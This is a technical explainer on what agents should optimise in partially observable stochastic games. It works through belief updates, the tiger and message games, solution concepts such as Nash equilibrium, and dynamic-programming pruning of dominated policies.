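# What agents should optimise in partially observable stochastic games

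## The two models and their combination

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents that act over time, each with its own partial view of the world. An agent can be anything that chooses actions, such as a robot in a warehouse team, a firm that sets prices, a poker player, or a program that bids in auctions. The model combines two older ones. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), from operations research, has a single agent that cannot see the state. The stochastic game, from game theory, has several agents that all see the full state. Each of these has a standard account of what its agents should optimise. For the POSG, researchers have proposed several rival accounts, which draw on both older models.

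### One agent and a hidden state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent sees the current state before choosing each action, and the next state and the reward depend only on that state and action.

In a POMDP the agent gets an observation instead of the state. The model therefore adds a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike and the robot sometimes rolls further than intended. If the robot reacted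 only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs a memory. Its policy therefore maps its history, meaning all its observations and actions so far, to a probability distribution over its next action.

Histories get longer with every step. Fortunately the agent can compress them into a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

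$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look the same. A move east or west succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east a second time, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure it is in the last cell, although no single observation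 distinguishes that cell from the first two.

Once the agent has its belief $b$, it can discard the history without losing anything it needs for planning. If two different histories lead to the same $b$, the agent has the same uncertainty about the current state after either one. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, so any plan the agent follows from then on yields the same probabilities of future observations and rewards in both cases. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) credits the proof to Smallwood and Sondik (1973). The result assumes that the agent knows $T$, $O$ and its correct starting belief, because the belief update uses all three.

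Rewards arrive one at a time, so the model also needs an optimality criterion, a rule that turns a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ into one number. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list three common ones:

- the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon;
- the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ over an endless run, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1;
- the average reward per step over an endless run.

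The discounted sum also equals the agent's expected total reward if the run stops after every step with probability $1-\gamma$. With a fixed horizon, the best action usually depends on how many steps remain. Under discounting, the expected number of remaining steps is always the same, and some optimal policy depends only on the belief.

With the discounted criterion, the highest expected reward $U(b)$ that the agent can get from belief $b$ onwards satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a belief to the values of the beliefs that may follow it:

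$$U(b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big\{\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,U(b^{a,o})\Big\}$$

Here $b^{a,o}$ stands for the updated belief. The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects, and the second is the discounted value of its possible next beliefs. In effect, the POMDP has become an MDP whose states are beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent with a correct model has beliefs that match the true probabilities, so the reward it expects is the reward it gets on average. Such an agent therefore can't earn reward merely by believing that it is in a good state. An action that only gathers information has value because it leads to better beliefs, so the equation needs no separate term for curiosity.

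Their tiger problem illustrates the equation. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door earns −100. The agent can also listen, which earns −1, and hear a growl from the left or the right, but it hears the growl on the wrong side 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random.

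Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose the agent has one step left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10p-100(1-p)=110p-100$, which is −45 at even odds. Listening yields −1 for certain, and no step remains in which to use the growl. The two are equal at $p=0.9$, so the agent opens the right-hand door when $p$ is above 0.9, opens the left-hand door, by symmetry, when $p$ is below 0.1, and listens in between. The value of each action is a straight line in $p$, and $U$ is the highest of the three lines at each $p$, so it is lowest in the middle and rises as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The same construction works for any finite horizon, with whole plans in place of single actions, so $U$ is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. Free information therefore never lowers a lone agent's expected reward.

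Starting from even odds, an agent needs two growls from the same side to get beyond 0.9, since the first takes it to 0.85 and the second to about 0.97. Growls from opposite sides cancel out. The optimal policy for the discounted, endless version is likewise to listen until one side is two growls ahead, then open the other door. But the 0.9 threshold applies to the last step. With two steps to go, the agent does best to listen first whatever it believes, because opening a door would relocate the tiger and leave the agent with no information for the final step. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%, it had to wait until one side was five growls ahead. A lead of four already makes it about 92% sure, but with more steps to come, another growl is still worth the penalty for listening.

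### Several agents and a visible state

Shapley (1953) defined the stochastic game in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step, all agents see the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determine a reward $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$ for each agent $i$ and the probabilities of the next state. An MDP is a stochastic game with one agent.

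Shapley studied games between two agents with exactly opposite rewards. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* gives the other conditions as finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance at every step that the game ends. That chance keeps the expected total reward finite, much as a discount factor does.

Neither agent in such a contest can simply look up its highest expected reward, because what a policy earns depends on the opponent. Shapley asked for the value of the game. This is a number $v$ with two properties: agent 1 has a policy that secures it at least $v$ on average whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 has a policy that holds agent 1 to at most $v$ whatever agent 1 does. He proved that every game of his kind has a value, and that both agents have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. He also found a procedure to compute them. In discounted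 form it rests on an equation close to Bellman's, with the maximum replaced by a maximum and a minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\;\mathbb E_{a_1\sim x,\;a_2\sim y}\Big[R_1(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\mathbf a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

Agent 1 picks a probability distribution $x$ over its actions in state $s$, and agent 2 picks a distribution $y$ over its own actions to minimise agent 1's payoff. Randomising matters because an opponent can often exploit a predictable choice.

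Once the rewards are no longer exact opposites, minimising the other agent's reward does not necessarily maximise one's own. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected reward against given policies of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. If the other agents all use fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP whose transitions and rewards account for the others' behaviour, and finding its best response means solving that MDP. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, credit Fink with the proof that equilibria in such policies exist for any number of agents and any rewards. They require that no agent can gain by changing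 its policy from any state, including states that play never reaches.

### The combined model

Now hide the state from all the agents and give each one its own observations. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write the result as a tuple which, with $\Omega_i$ for the observation sets, reads

$$\langle I,\;S,\;b_0,\;\{A_i\},\;\{\Omega_i\},\;P,\;\{R_i\}\rangle$$

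The set $I$ contains the agents, numbered 1 to $n$, $S$ is the set of states, and $b_0$ is the probability distribution of the first state. Each agent $i$ has a set $A_i$ of actions, a set $\Omega_i$ of observations and a reward function $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$. Joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and joint observation $\mathbf o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$ with probability $P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a)$. Each agent $i$ receives only its own part of the joint observation, $o_i$.

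By time $t$, agent $i$ has the history $h_i^t=(o_i^0,a_i^0,\dots,a_i^{t-1},o_i^t)$, where the first observation may be blank. Its policy $\pi_i$ maps each history to a probability distribution over $A_i$. The history includes other agents' actions only if the observations reveal them, which depends on the environment, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The same is true of the agent's own rewards. Agents randomise separately, so *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) writes the probability of a joint action as the product of the probabilities that each agent's policy gives to its own action, given its own history.

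A choice of policy for every agent, together with the tuple, determines the probability of every possible course of play. The expected reward of agent $i$, under the discounted criterion, is then

$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]$$

For a fixed horizon the sum stops early and $\gamma$ can be 1; the long-run average takes the place of the sum in the third criterion. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The best responses of agent $i$, as *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines them, form the set

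$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

The best response $\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ is a set because more than one policy may be optimal. A combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium of the POSG when $\pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ for every agent $i$.

The earlier models are special cases of the POSG, and *State Uncertainty*, a 2022 textbook chapter, sets two of the derivations as an exercise. With a single agent, the POSG is a POMDP, and the equilibrium condition reduces to maximisation because there are no other agents to respond to. If every agent observes the true state, the POSG is a stochastic game. If all agents have the same reward function and their observations are unrestricted, it is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Game theorists call this model a common-payoff POSG, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that both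 names refer to the same tuple.

| Model | Agents | What each agent sees | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one |
| POMDP | one | its own observations | one |
| Stochastic game | several | the state | one per agent |
| Dec-POMDP | several | its own observations | one, common to all |
| POSG | several | its own observations | one per agent |

Bernstein and colleagues state the objective of each agent in a POSG as "to maximize the sum of rewards it receives during the game". The same words would describe an agent's objective in a POMDP. An example from *State Uncertainty* helps show what they refer to in each case. Two caregivers look after a baby that is either hungry or sated. Neither can see which, but both hear whether it cries, an unreliable sign of hunger. Each can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. Feeding reduces a caregiver's reward by 5, or by 2.5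 if the other one feeds too.

Suppose the caregivers act twice, once before they hear anything and once after. A plan without randomisation then specifies a first action, a second action in case of crying and a second action in case of quiet, so each caregiver has $3\times3\times3=27$ plans. A caregiver alone with the baby could compare the expected rewards of the 27 plans and pick the plan with the largest. This is the POMDP's objective, $\max_\pi J(\pi)$. With two caregivers, $J_1$ and $J_2$ each form a table with 27 rows and 27 columns, where caregiver 1 chooses the row and caregiver 2 chooses the column. In general, $J_i$ depends on all $n$ policies, but agent $i$ chooses only its own.

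## Why maximising expected reward no longer picks out a policy

A caregiver's best plan can depend on the other caregiver's plan. This is one of three reasons why an agent can't choose a policy just by maximising expected reward, and it arises even in stochastic games, where everyone sees the state. The other two arise when the state is hidden. The agents end up with different beliefs, and no agent can update its belief without assuming something about how the others act.

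### Rewards depend on the other agents' policies

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works through a small stochastic game between two agents with opposite rewards. Play alternates between two states whatever the agents do, and the discount factor is 0.9. In state 0, agent 1 gets 1 if the two actions match and −1 if they differ. In state 1, agent 1's first action earns it 0 if agent 2 chooses its first action and 3 if agent 2 chooses its second. Agent 1's second action earns it 2 and −1 in those two cases. Suppose that in both states agent 1 chooses its first action 80% of the time and agent 2 chooses its first action 25% of the time. Agent 1's expected discounted reward from state 0 is then 6.71.

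The expected reward of 6.71 is well above the value of the game, 4.74, which is the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself. But if agent 2 switches to its best response while agent 1 keeps the same policy, agent 1's expected reward falls to −1.26 under the same payoffs. The expected reward of agent 1's policy is therefore defined only for a given policy of agent 2.

Bellman's equation has the same problem, because it takes a maximum over actions that a single agent controls. Suppose each of two agents has two actions in some state. If both choose their first action, agent 1 gets 9 from then on and agent 2 gets 0. After any other joint action, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 9. The maximum for agent 1 is 9, but agent 1 can get it only if agent 2 accepts 0 instead of 9, and at a Nash equilibrium agent 1 gets 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses this table to argue that Bellman's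 equation has no canonical version for several agents. The table does not determine which rule should turn it into one number per agent, so somebody has to choose the rule. Shapley could use a maximum and a minimum because his agents had opposite rewards.

### The agents have no belief in common

Hidden states cause a separate problem, even when all agents want the same thing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives another example, in which a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability and two rescuers must each enter one of the doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time. If rescuer 1 hears "left" and rescuer 2 hears "right", rescuer 1 believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left, while rescuer 2 gives this a probability of 0.2. Someone who had heard both signals would give it 0.5. All three have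 applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their beliefs don't depend on anyone's policy, since neither rescuer has acted yet.

In a POMDP, $U(b)$ gives the value of a belief $b$, and the agent that plans with $U$ knows $b$. A similar recursion for the rescuers would need a belief that both of them know, so that each could work out from it what both will do next. They have no such belief, because rescuer 1 knows that its own belief is 0.8 but gives only a 68% chance that rescuer 2 heard the same signal. Bernstein and colleagues name the lack of a shared belief as the main obstacle to dynamic programming in POSGs.

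Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) conclude in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* that the members of a robot team cannot simply run single-agent methods in parallel. If each rescuer planned as though it were alone, it would enter the door its signal pointed to, and the two would split up 32% of the time. Whether this is acceptable depends on the penalty for splitting up, which a lone rescuer would have no reason to consider.

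To plan, each agent needs probabilities for the state together with whatever will determine the other agents' actions. Suppose rescuer 1 learns that rescuer 2's sensor is broken and gives random signals. Rescuer 1's belief about the victim stays at 0.8, but its prediction of where rescuer 2 will go changes, and its own best choice may change too. So two histories that lead to the same belief about the state are no longer interchangeable, although they would be in a POMDP.

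Bernstein and colleagues extend the belief in this way, so that agent $i$'s belief covers every combination of a state and the plans that the other agents might follow from then on. Their algorithm checks each of agent $i$'s plans against every belief the agent could have and discards the plans the agent never needs. It does not determine which belief the agent should hold. Information that all the agents have in common can partly replace the missing shared belief, and some equilibrium definitions rely on this.

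### The message game

A small game illustrates the remaining difficulty. The state is $L$ with probability 0.3 and $R$ with probability 0.7. Agent 1 sees the state and sends message $x$ or $y$. Agent 2 sees only the message and guesses whether the state is $L$ or $R$. Both agents know these rules and probabilities.

We can write this as a two-step POSG. At the first step, agent 1 observes the state and sends its message, while agent 2 has nothing to do. At the second step, agent 2 observes the message and guesses, agent 1 has nothing to do, and both agents receive their rewards.

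Suppose agent 2 receives $x$. How likely is $L$? Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 sends $x$ in state $L$, and $q$ the probability that it sends $x$ in state $R$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(L\mid x)=\frac{0.3\,p}{0.3\,p+0.7\,q}$$

If agent 1 uses $x$ to mean $L$, then $p=1$ and $q=0$, and after seeing $x$ agent 2 should assign $L$ probability 1. If agent 1 uses $x$ to mean $R$, then $p=0$ and $q=1$, and the probability of $L$ is 0. If agent 1 always sends $x$, then $p=q=1$ and the probability stays at 0.3. Depending on $p$ and $q$, the same observation can therefore justify any probability from 0 to 1. To be right as often as possible, agent 2 should guess $L$ after $x$ if $q$ is less than three sevenths of $p$, and $R$ if $q$ is greater. But $p$ and $q$ are agent 1's policy, which the POSG does not specify.

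In a POMDP, an agent can always carry out its update, because the model gives the observation function and the agent knows its own last action. Here the other agent's action also matters. With two agents, the update for agent $i$'s belief about the state and the other agent's history $h_j$ is

$$b_i'(s',h_j')\;\propto\;\sum_{s}P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a)\;\pi_j(a_j\mid h_j)\;b_i(s,h_j)$$

where $h_j'$ is $h_j$ followed by agent $j$'s latest action and observation. The model supplies $P$, and agent $i$ knows its own action and observation. The factor $\pi_j$ has to come from somewhere else.

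Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, point out that this is circular, because computing the beliefs requires the other agents' policies, which are part of what one is trying to find. Their method postpones the problem. It computes a probability distribution over states for each joint history, which requires no policies, and groups the joint histories that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent's true belief lies between the lowest and highest probability in its group. In the message game this range doesn't help, because a joint history includes what agent 1 saw. The group for $x$ contains one history in which the state is certainly $L$ and another in which it is certainly $R$, so agent 2 learns only that its belief in $L$ is between 0 and 1.

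Some theorists rule the difficulty out by assumption. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu et al., 2025) assumes "strategy independence of beliefs". Under this assumption, the information all agents have in common must support the same probabilities for the state and for each agent's private information, whichever combination of policies produced it. This holds, for example, if the agents share all their observations and actions. The message game violates the assumption because both agents know that agent 1 sent $x$, which supports a belief of 1 under one policy and 0.3 under another. The assumption is a substantial restriction, since it excludes games in which an agent's actions reveal what it privately knows.

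Without the assumption, defining beliefs requires specifying a policy for every agent. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines them this way, and only for histories with positive probability under the chosen policies. For instance, if agent 1 always sends $x$, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero after $y$.

### Three versions of the rewards

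So far agent 1 could have been a machine with a fixed, published policy. Agent 2 would then face an ordinary POMDP. If the machine had a memory that agent 2 could not see, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that it would simply become part of the hidden state. The trouble starts when agent 1 also chooses its policy for a reason. The reward functions now matter, and the message game comes in three versions:

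- Common: both agents get 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.
- Opposed: for a right guess agent 2 gets 1 and agent 1 gets −1. Both get 0 for a wrong one.
- Mixed: agent 2 gets 1 for a right guess, and agent 1 gets 1 whenever the guess is $L$, right or wrong. Otherwise they get 0.

Each agent has four deterministic policies. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the probability that agent 2 guesses right, and the second is the probability that it guesses $L$.

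| Agent 1 sends | Agent 2 guesses $L$ after $x$, $R$ after $y$ | $R$ after $x$, $L$ after $y$ | always $L$ | always $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ in state $L$, $y$ in state $R$ | 1 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 1 | 0.7 / 0 |
| $y$ in state $L$, $x$ in state $R$ | 0 / 0.7 | 1 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 1 | 0.7 / 0 |
| always $x$ | 0.3 / 1 | 0.7 / 0 | 0.3 / 1 | 0.7 / 0 |
| always $y$ | 0.7 / 0 | 0.3 / 1 | 0.3 / 1 | 0.7 / 0 |

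The first number is agent 2's expected reward in all three versions. Agent 1's expected reward is the first number in the common version, the negative of the first number in the opposed version, and the second number in the mixed version.

Agent 2 therefore has the same reward function and the same table of expected rewards in every version. If it has reasons to behave differently across versions, those reasons can only come from agent 1's rewards, which do not enter $J_2$. In a POMDP, by contrast, an agent needs only its own reward function and its model of the environment to choose a policy.

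In the common version, agent 2 cannot predict agent 1's policy from agent 1's rewards. Suppose agent 2 expects $x$ to mean $L$. If agent 1 foresees this, it should use $x$ for $L$, and the expectation comes true. But the same holds if agent 2 expects $x$ to mean $R$, and the rewards do not favour either code. If the agents settle on different codes, agent 2 always guesses wrong.

In the opposed version, the reasoning goes in a circle. Suppose again that agent 2 expects $x$ to mean $L$ and guesses $L$ when it sees $x$. Agent 1 does best to send $x$ in state $R$ and $y$ in state $L$, so that every guess is wrong. If agent 2 foresees this, it reverses its guesses. Agent 1 should then send $x$ in state $L$ and $y$ in state $R$, which brings agent 2 back to its original expectation.

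The mixed version fails in a different way. Agent 1 prefers the guess $L$ in both states, so if agent 2 guesses $L$ after $x$, agent 1 always sends $x$. But then $x$ carries no information, $L$ has a probability of only 0.3, and agent 2 should guess $R$ instead.

In each case agent 2's belief about the state depends on what it thinks agent 1 will do, which depends on what agent 1 thinks agent 2 will do, and so on. *State Uncertainty* gives this regress as one reason agents in a POSG cannot maintain belief states as they would in a POMDP, and uses policies that require no belief, such as the caregivers' conditional plans. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead model the nested beliefs explicitly, up to some depth.

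### Four things called "the objective"

Part of the confusion about what agents in a POSG should optimise comes from the word "objective", which researchers use for at least four things. One is the reward function $R_i$, which is part of the tuple. Another is the optimality criterion, which turns a stream of rewards into one number. Definitions of the POSG usually include this criterion in the tuple or state it alongside. Becker and Sunberg put both a horizon and a discount factor into their tuple, whereas Bernstein and colleagues leave both out and specify a finite horizon in the text. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) defines a stochastic game and then adds that one also needs a way to aggregate each agent's rewards, such as a discounted sum or a long-run average. The choice of criterion hardly matters in the message game,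 because each agent receives only one reward.

With these two in place, every combination of policies gives each agent a number. In a POMDP, the best policy is the one with the highest number. A POSG also needs a solution concept to define which combinations of policies count as solutions. Statements like "each agent maximises its own reward" tend to obscure this step. For example, *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) gives each agent the goal of maximising its own expected discounted reward, using a formula that would suit a single agent equally well. The formula describes each agent's goal well, but it is incomplete as a definition of the right policy because the expectation depends on the other agents' policies, which the formula does not include.

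*Reinforcement Learning* explicitly contrasts the single-agent problem $\max_\pi J(\pi)$ with a strategic problem in which each agent must take the others' policies into account. Becker and Sunberg go further and remark that a POSG does not always have a well-defined optimum, whether local or global, because each agent's expected reward depends on the joint policy and the agents' reward functions may conflict. They note that there are several possible solution concepts and adopt the most common one, Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues also contrast the optimal policy one seeks in a POMDP with the equilibria one usually seeks in a POSG. They use Nash equilibrium for two agents with opposed rewards and weaker, correlated kinds of equilibrium for the general case.

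In *Multi-Agent Learning I*, Albrecht asks students "what should π optimise?" if the agents' rewards differ. The lecture slides list several possible answers, including minimax solutions, Nash and correlated equilibria, social welfare, fairness and the absence of regret. For agents with a common reward, the slides give a single objective, finding the joint policy with the highest expected reward. Yet the common-reward case is a special case of the same model. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, making the rewards equal changes the question that researchers ask but not the tuple.

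The remaining thing that people call the objective is the problem that someone wants to solve, and this depends on who that someone is. In the mixed version of the message game, four people could reasonably ask for "the solution" and mean different things:

- Agent 2 has just received $x$ and must guess. It needs a probability for $L$, and therefore an opinion about agent 1's policy.
- The designer of agent 2 must program a response to both messages in advance. If agent 1 may find out what the program does, "guess $L$ after $x$" is a poor choice, because agent 1 can send $x$ in both states and agent 2 will be right only 30% of the time. A program that always guesses $R$ is right 70% of the time.
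- The designer of both agents controls both policies and has no need to predict either. This designer has to decide how to weigh the two agents' rewards.
- An outside analyst, such as an economist who studies a market, controls nothing and wants to know what the agents will do.

The third of these problems looks the most like ordinary optimisation, but it still needs a rule for combining the agents' rewards. Suppose the designer adds the two expected rewards. The total is then 1.3 whenever agent 2 guesses $L$ in state $L$, no matter what it guesses in state $R$. Fully informative messages therefore score the same as always guessing $L$, although agent 2's expected reward is 1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. In the opposed version the total is always 0, so adding the rewards doesn't favour any policy over another.

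Suppose instead that the designer wants the worse-off agent to do as well as possible. Agent 1 should then always send $x$ in state $L$ and send it half the time in state $R$, and agent 2 should guess $L$ after $x$ and $R$ after $y$. Each agent gets an expected reward of 0.65. But $L$ has a probability of only 0.46 after $x$, so agent 2 would guess $R$ instead if it were free to maximise its own reward. The designer's best plan therefore need not be a best response for either agent.

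Shoham and colleagues found that researchers in multi-agent learning were pursuing several such agendas without saying which, which made results hard to evaluate and compare. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors, where the only Nash equilibrium has both players choose each move with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against everyone, including opponents with obvious habits, so someone who wants to win a tournament needs to predict how the other entrants will play. The winner of a 2005 tournament in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, claimed to have read the opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues still expect two players who repeat the game for long enough to end up near the equilibrium, especially if the players are computer programs, which can easily choose at random.

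*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, calls the field's learning goals "vague at times" and distinguishes two. The first is for all the agents to converge to a Nash equilibrium through learning. The second is to find the best way for a particular agent to learn, given a fixed class of other agents it may meet. According to the survey, the first goal is reasonable for agents that are fully rational and can reason about each other without limit, but doubtful for agents in practice, which can only reason a few steps deep.

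The second goal is easy to find in recent work on POSGs. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) starts from a standard two-player model with a reward function for each player. It calls one player the hero and the other the adversary, and studies how the hero should choose from a fixed library of policies without knowing how rational the adversary is. An equilibrium analysis could start from the same model, but it would also have to find a policy for the adversary.

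## Dominance and Nash equilibrium

An agent can rule out some policies without predicting what anyone else will do. In the message game, whatever agent 1 sends, agent 2 is right 70% of the time if it always guesses $R$ and 30% of the time if it always guesses $L$, so it never has a reason to always guess $L$. The least demanding solution concept for a POSG discards only the policies an agent never needs and leaves the choice among the rest open. Nash equilibrium is much more demanding, but it is a condition on all the agents' policies together, and game theorists have long disagreed about how useful it is to an agent that controls only its own policy.

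### Discarding policies that an agent never needs

One policy strictly dominates another if it gives the agent more reward against every combination of the other agents' policies. Very weak dominance requires only that it give at least as much, so two policies with identical rewards very weakly dominate each other. The dominating policy may also be a random mixture of several policies. Once an agent discards its dominated policies, the other agents can ignore them, and more of their own policies may become dominated. Iterated elimination repeats this process until no dominated policies remain. The later rounds assume that the agents know the others are rational.

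One could do all this on a table of complete plans like the caregivers' 27 by 27 table, but such tables quickly become enormous. The 2004 algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues eliminates plans without ever writing out the table. It represents a plan as a policy tree. The root gives the first action, and each possible observation leads along a branch to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. The algorithm starts with the last step of the game and works backwards. Write $Q_i$ for the set of trees that agent $i$ still has. Each round then goes as follows:

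1. For each agent, the algorithm forms every tree that is one step longer and continues with trees in $Q_i$. With $|A_i|$ actions and $|\Omega_i|$ observations, $|Q_i|$ trees grow into $|A_i|\,|Q_i|^{|\Omega_i|}$.
2. It computes the expected reward $v_j(s,q_{-i})$ of each new tree $j$ for every state $s$ and every combination $q_{-i}$ of the other agents' trees.
3. It picks an agent and removes a tree if, at every belief over the states and the others' trees, $S\times Q_{-i}$, some other tree does at least as well.
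4. It repeats the third step, for all agents in turn, until it can remove nothing more.

There are infinitely many beliefs, but a single linear programme can test all of them at once. Tree $j$ can go exactly when there are probabilities $p(k)$ over the agent's other trees such that

$$\sum_{k\neq j}p(k)\,v_k(s,q_{-i})\;\ge\;v_j(s,q_{-i})\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } q_{-i}$$

This is very weak dominance by a lottery. With a single agent, $q_{-i}$ drops out, leaving the standard pruning test for a POMDP. In the tiger problem, this test would remove any plan whose line is not the highest at any belief.

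Bernstein and colleagues prove that the procedure amounts to iterated elimination of very weakly dominated policies in the full table. If the algorithm prunes a short tree $q$, then replacing $q$ with the lottery $p$ in any full-length plan that contains it does not lower the agent's expected reward, whatever state the game has reached by then and whatever the others do. The changed plan randomises partway through the game, but because the agent remembers its own history, a lottery over full-length plans before the start can reproduce it. That lottery very weakly dominates the original plan. Pruning one short tree therefore eliminates every full-length plan that contains it.

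They tried the algorithm on a radio channel that two nodes share. Each node can hold one message and must decide at every step whether to send it. A message that gets through earns each node 1, but if both send at once, neither message gets through. Once its message gets through, node 1 receives a new one with probability 0.9 at each step, and node 2 with probability 0.1. Both start with a message. The best pair of four-step plans earns each node an expected total of 3.89. The nodes can achieve this with a fixed timetable in which node 1 sends at the first step, node 2 at the second, and node 1 at the third and fourth. The first two messages are certain to get through, and node 1 has a message to send with probability 0.99 at the third step and 0.9 at the fourth.

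Kumar and Zilberstein (2009), in *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, report that pruning leaves 6 trees per node for two steps, 20 for three and 300 for four. Without pruning there would be 8, 128 and 32,768, so at four steps the algorithm keeps about 1%. That is still too many to continue, because the next round would turn 300 trees into 180,000 per node and evaluate each against all 180,000 of the other node's. Kumar and Zilberstein therefore also discard trees that are better than the rest by only a small margin, and cap the number at 30 per node. Their better variant reaches 100 steps with a total of 82.10, against 48.39 for random play. If node 1 kept sending after the opening timetable, the total would be about 90.3, so the approximation falls at least 9% short of the best possible total on this problem.

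### When pruning removes too much

If all agents have the same reward function, pruning always leaves an optimal joint policy. Suppose the algorithm removes agent 1's plan in an optimal joint policy. With the other agents' plans unchanged, some lottery over agent 1's remaining plans earns at least as much, and so does the best plan in that lottery. Because the reward is shared, every agent does at least as well as before. After the last round, it is enough to evaluate the surviving joint policies from the starting distribution $b_0$ and pick the best.

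When agents have different reward functions, removing a policy can greatly reduce one agent's reward without affecting another's. For example, in a message game where agent 1 gets a fixed reward whatever agent 2 guesses, all of agent 1's policies very weakly dominate one another, so the algorithm keeps only one, which depends on the order of the tests. If it keeps "always $x$", agent 2 guesses correctly 70% of the time, although an informative code would have let it guess correctly every time without reducing agent 1's reward.

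Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be undesirable to remove some very weakly dominated policies. Even pruning only strictly dominated trees can remove plans that are not strictly dominated as a whole, because the dominated part of a plan may be one that play never reaches. Threats that an agent would not carry out are an example. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether a similar algorithm could remove only the strictly dominated plans or only the weakly dominated ones.

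Even strict dominance can have unwelcome results when the game has many steps. Shoham and colleagues discuss the following game, in which the first number is the row player's reward:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up in either column. If the players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, the algorithm first discards Up in the last round, then Right, because Left is the best response to Down. It then discards the same actions one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. This leaves Down and Left, which earn the players 2 and 1 per round. But Shoham and colleagues point out that a row player who keeps choosing Up may teach an attentive opponent to answer with Right, which earns them 3 and 2. The argument against Up depends on the column player also reasoning backwards from the last round. Up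 may be the better choice against a column player who learns from experience instead.

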